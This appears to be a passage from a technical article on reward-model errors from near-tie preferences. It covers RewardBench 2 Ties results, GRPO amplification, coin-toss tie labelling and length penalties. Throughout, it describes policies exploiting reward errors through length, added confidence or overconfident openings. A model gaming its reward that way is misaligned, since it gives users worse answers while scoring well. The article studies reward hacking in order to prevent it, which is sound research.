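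*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem in its "Ties" section, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and more credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 3, "violet" 1 and the wrong answer, "brown", 0.2, with the other correct answers between "red" and "violet". Every correct answer outscores "brown", but "red" beats "violet" by 2 points, while "violet" beats "brown" by only 0.8. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of "red" over "violet" by about 55, but those of "violet" over "brown" by only about 5. The policy therefore learns an arbitrary preference among correct answers much more strongly than it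 learns to avoid the wrong one.

The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on this section in 2025. The best overall model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 81.2. The team also trained its own reward models on two collections of preference data. These are the Ties scores of the best overall model in each setting:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
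|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Combining the datasets gave the highest score each time. We would expect this if some of the arbitrary differences came from random errors that average out with more data. With only 102 prompts, though, a score has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so only the Qwen improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain.

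The test does not account for the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 would not change the result, but it would make a policy respond far more strongly. The test's questions also have clearly right and wrong answers, whereas many near ties in human preference data do not. Scores on this section were less closely related to performance on other tasks than scores on most other sections were, but those tasks did not measure whether a model favours one correct answer over another.

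Favouring "red" over "violet" gives users less variety but doesn't make any answer worse. A difference in reward is more dangerous when it depends on a feature the policy can keep increasing. If the reward model scores "Red, a warm and vivid color" above "Red", the policy can keep adding descriptions long after they stop being useful.

### When small errors have large effects

As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. Doubling the scores in the length example would therefore make responses 10.8 units longer instead of 5.4, and 2 units better instead of 1. The ratio of added length to added quality would stay the same, but the policy would move further from the responses on which the reward model is reliable. Developers can correct inflated scores by rescaling them or raising β.

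Llama 2's margins widen some reward gaps more than others. Suppose annotators call their length-based choices "slightly better" and a one-unit improvement in quality "significantly better". With the large margins of 1 and 3 for these labels, the gap for a unit of length grows from 0.30 to 0.55, and the gap for a unit of quality grows from 2.00 to 4.86. If the length effect stays linear, ten extra units of length now add 5.5 points instead of 3. At β = 0.5, that multiplies a response's odds by about 60,000 instead of 400.

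But the margin increases the reward's weight on quality more than its weight on length, so raising β can turn this into an advantage. At a β of about 1.2, quality would have the same influence as it did without the margin, while ten units of length would multiply the odds by only about 90. This works only if annotators recognise that their length-based preferences are slight. If they label those choices "significantly better", the margin makes the problem worse.

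Another risk arises when reward scores have two peaks, as in Llama 2. Few responses score between the peaks, so a small change that moves a response from the lower group to the upper one greatly increases its reward. If a confident opening sentence can move a response this way, the policy will quickly learn to write one.

Some training methods enlarge small errors in the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores a group of responses to the same prompt. In its original form, it then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce the same training signal as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the four responses are equally good and the tiny differences come from length, training pushes the policy strongly towards longer responses. The errors reported for ordinal regression are small, but their size would offer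 little protection against this.

### Labelling ties as ties

If people must choose a winner in near ties and 57% pick the longer response, the reward model learns to favour length. Deciding the same near ties by coin toss would instead teach it that length doesn't matter.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe a way to remove spurious features, which predict people's choices in the training data without making a response better. Drawing on earlier work, they explain that a model can learn such a feature because winning responses have more of it on average, or because it tends to accompany real improvements. More data of the same kind removes neither cause. Their method adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and labels the winner of each pair by coin toss.

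Averaged over both possible labels, the loss for a tie with score gap m is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is the loss for a soft label of 0.5. It pulls the score gap m towards zero with a strength of ½ · tanh(m / 2). This strength is zero when the scores are equal, so ties that the model already scores equally contribute no gradient.

Ties with a large difference in an unwanted feature are the most useful for reducing the reward model's weight on that feature. Suppose a dataset contains near ties in which lengths differ by one unit and 57% of people choose the longer response. Adding an equal number of coin-toss ties with the same length gap reduces the weight on length from 0.3 to 0.15. Adding a tenth as many ties, but with a gap of ten units, reduces it to about 0.03.

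Moya and colleagues found a similar advantage when they selected ties with the largest score gaps. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as a building's age correlated with better value, then tested it on hotels for which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, safe responses usually contained more emojis during training and fewer during testing. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties.

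These are clear gains, but the team knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. That is much harder with confidence or politeness, because they can be part of a good answer. The method also leaves the original biased pairs in the data, so the ties it adds have to counteract their effect.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tries to cancel the bias directly. It marks the response with the less favoured style as the winner of every tie, and weights these pairs so that the average style difference starts at zero. This can work only if the developers estimate the bias correctly, since too much weight would create the opposite preference, a risk that coin-toss labels avoid. Cancelling the average also doesn't address a style that tends to accompany accurate answers.

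### Penalising one feature can encourage another

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can shift the problem elsewhere, although it seems simpler. Lamparth and colleagues trained their Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
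| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and the measure of flattery did not change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy started to exploit confidence when longer responses no longer raised its reward. The penalty clearly caused the changes, but the reason is less certain. Shorter responses leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so a length penalty could make a model more confident and less accurate even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Penalising confidence as well would help to distinguish the two explanations.

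A correction for length bias can also succeed on average but fail within individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the length bias was larger in magnitude than before the correction. A policy trains on responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one it can exploit.

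The paper proves that no measurement on a fixed set of test responses can reliably show whether a correction worked, even if the test includes the true reward. The same corrected reward model can help one starting policy and harm another. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 produced a policy that averaged only 54.5 on other tasks, barely above its starting score of 54.1, while a reward model that scored 55.6 produced a policy that averaged 60.7. The higher-scoring reward model and its policy started from differently trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and this mismatch seems to have mattered more than the reward model's accuracy.

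Developers therefore need to train a policy, or at least pick the responses that the reward model scores highest, and then measure several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another.

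### Do near ties cause the reward hacking that developers see?

These experiments support individual steps in the argument, but none tests the whole sequence from close human choices to a policy that exploits the resulting reward errors. In Moya and colleagues' tasks, the spurious features accompanied real differences in quality, so the model learned them from clear preferences. Cho and colleagues added ties with arbitrary winners, but measured win rates rather than changes in length or confidence. Lamparth and colleagues used a reward model that was already trained, so their results cannot show which training pairs led it to favour any feature.

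Clear preferences could produce the same kind of reward hacking. If better answers are usually longer, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores even if its training data contains no near ties. It may also inherit a bias toward certain styles from the language model used to initialise it.

A direct test would be to train three reward models on human comparisons with strength ratings. The first would use the annotators' choices on every pair, the second would use coin-toss labels for the near ties, and the third would replace the near ties with clear pairs. Researchers would then train a policy against each reward model, let all three policies move equally far from the starting model, and have people judge the responses. If the policy trained on the original choices became wordier or more overconfident than the other two without giving better answers, the near ties would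 be responsible. If all three policies changed in the same way, the cause would lie in the clear preferences or the starting model.
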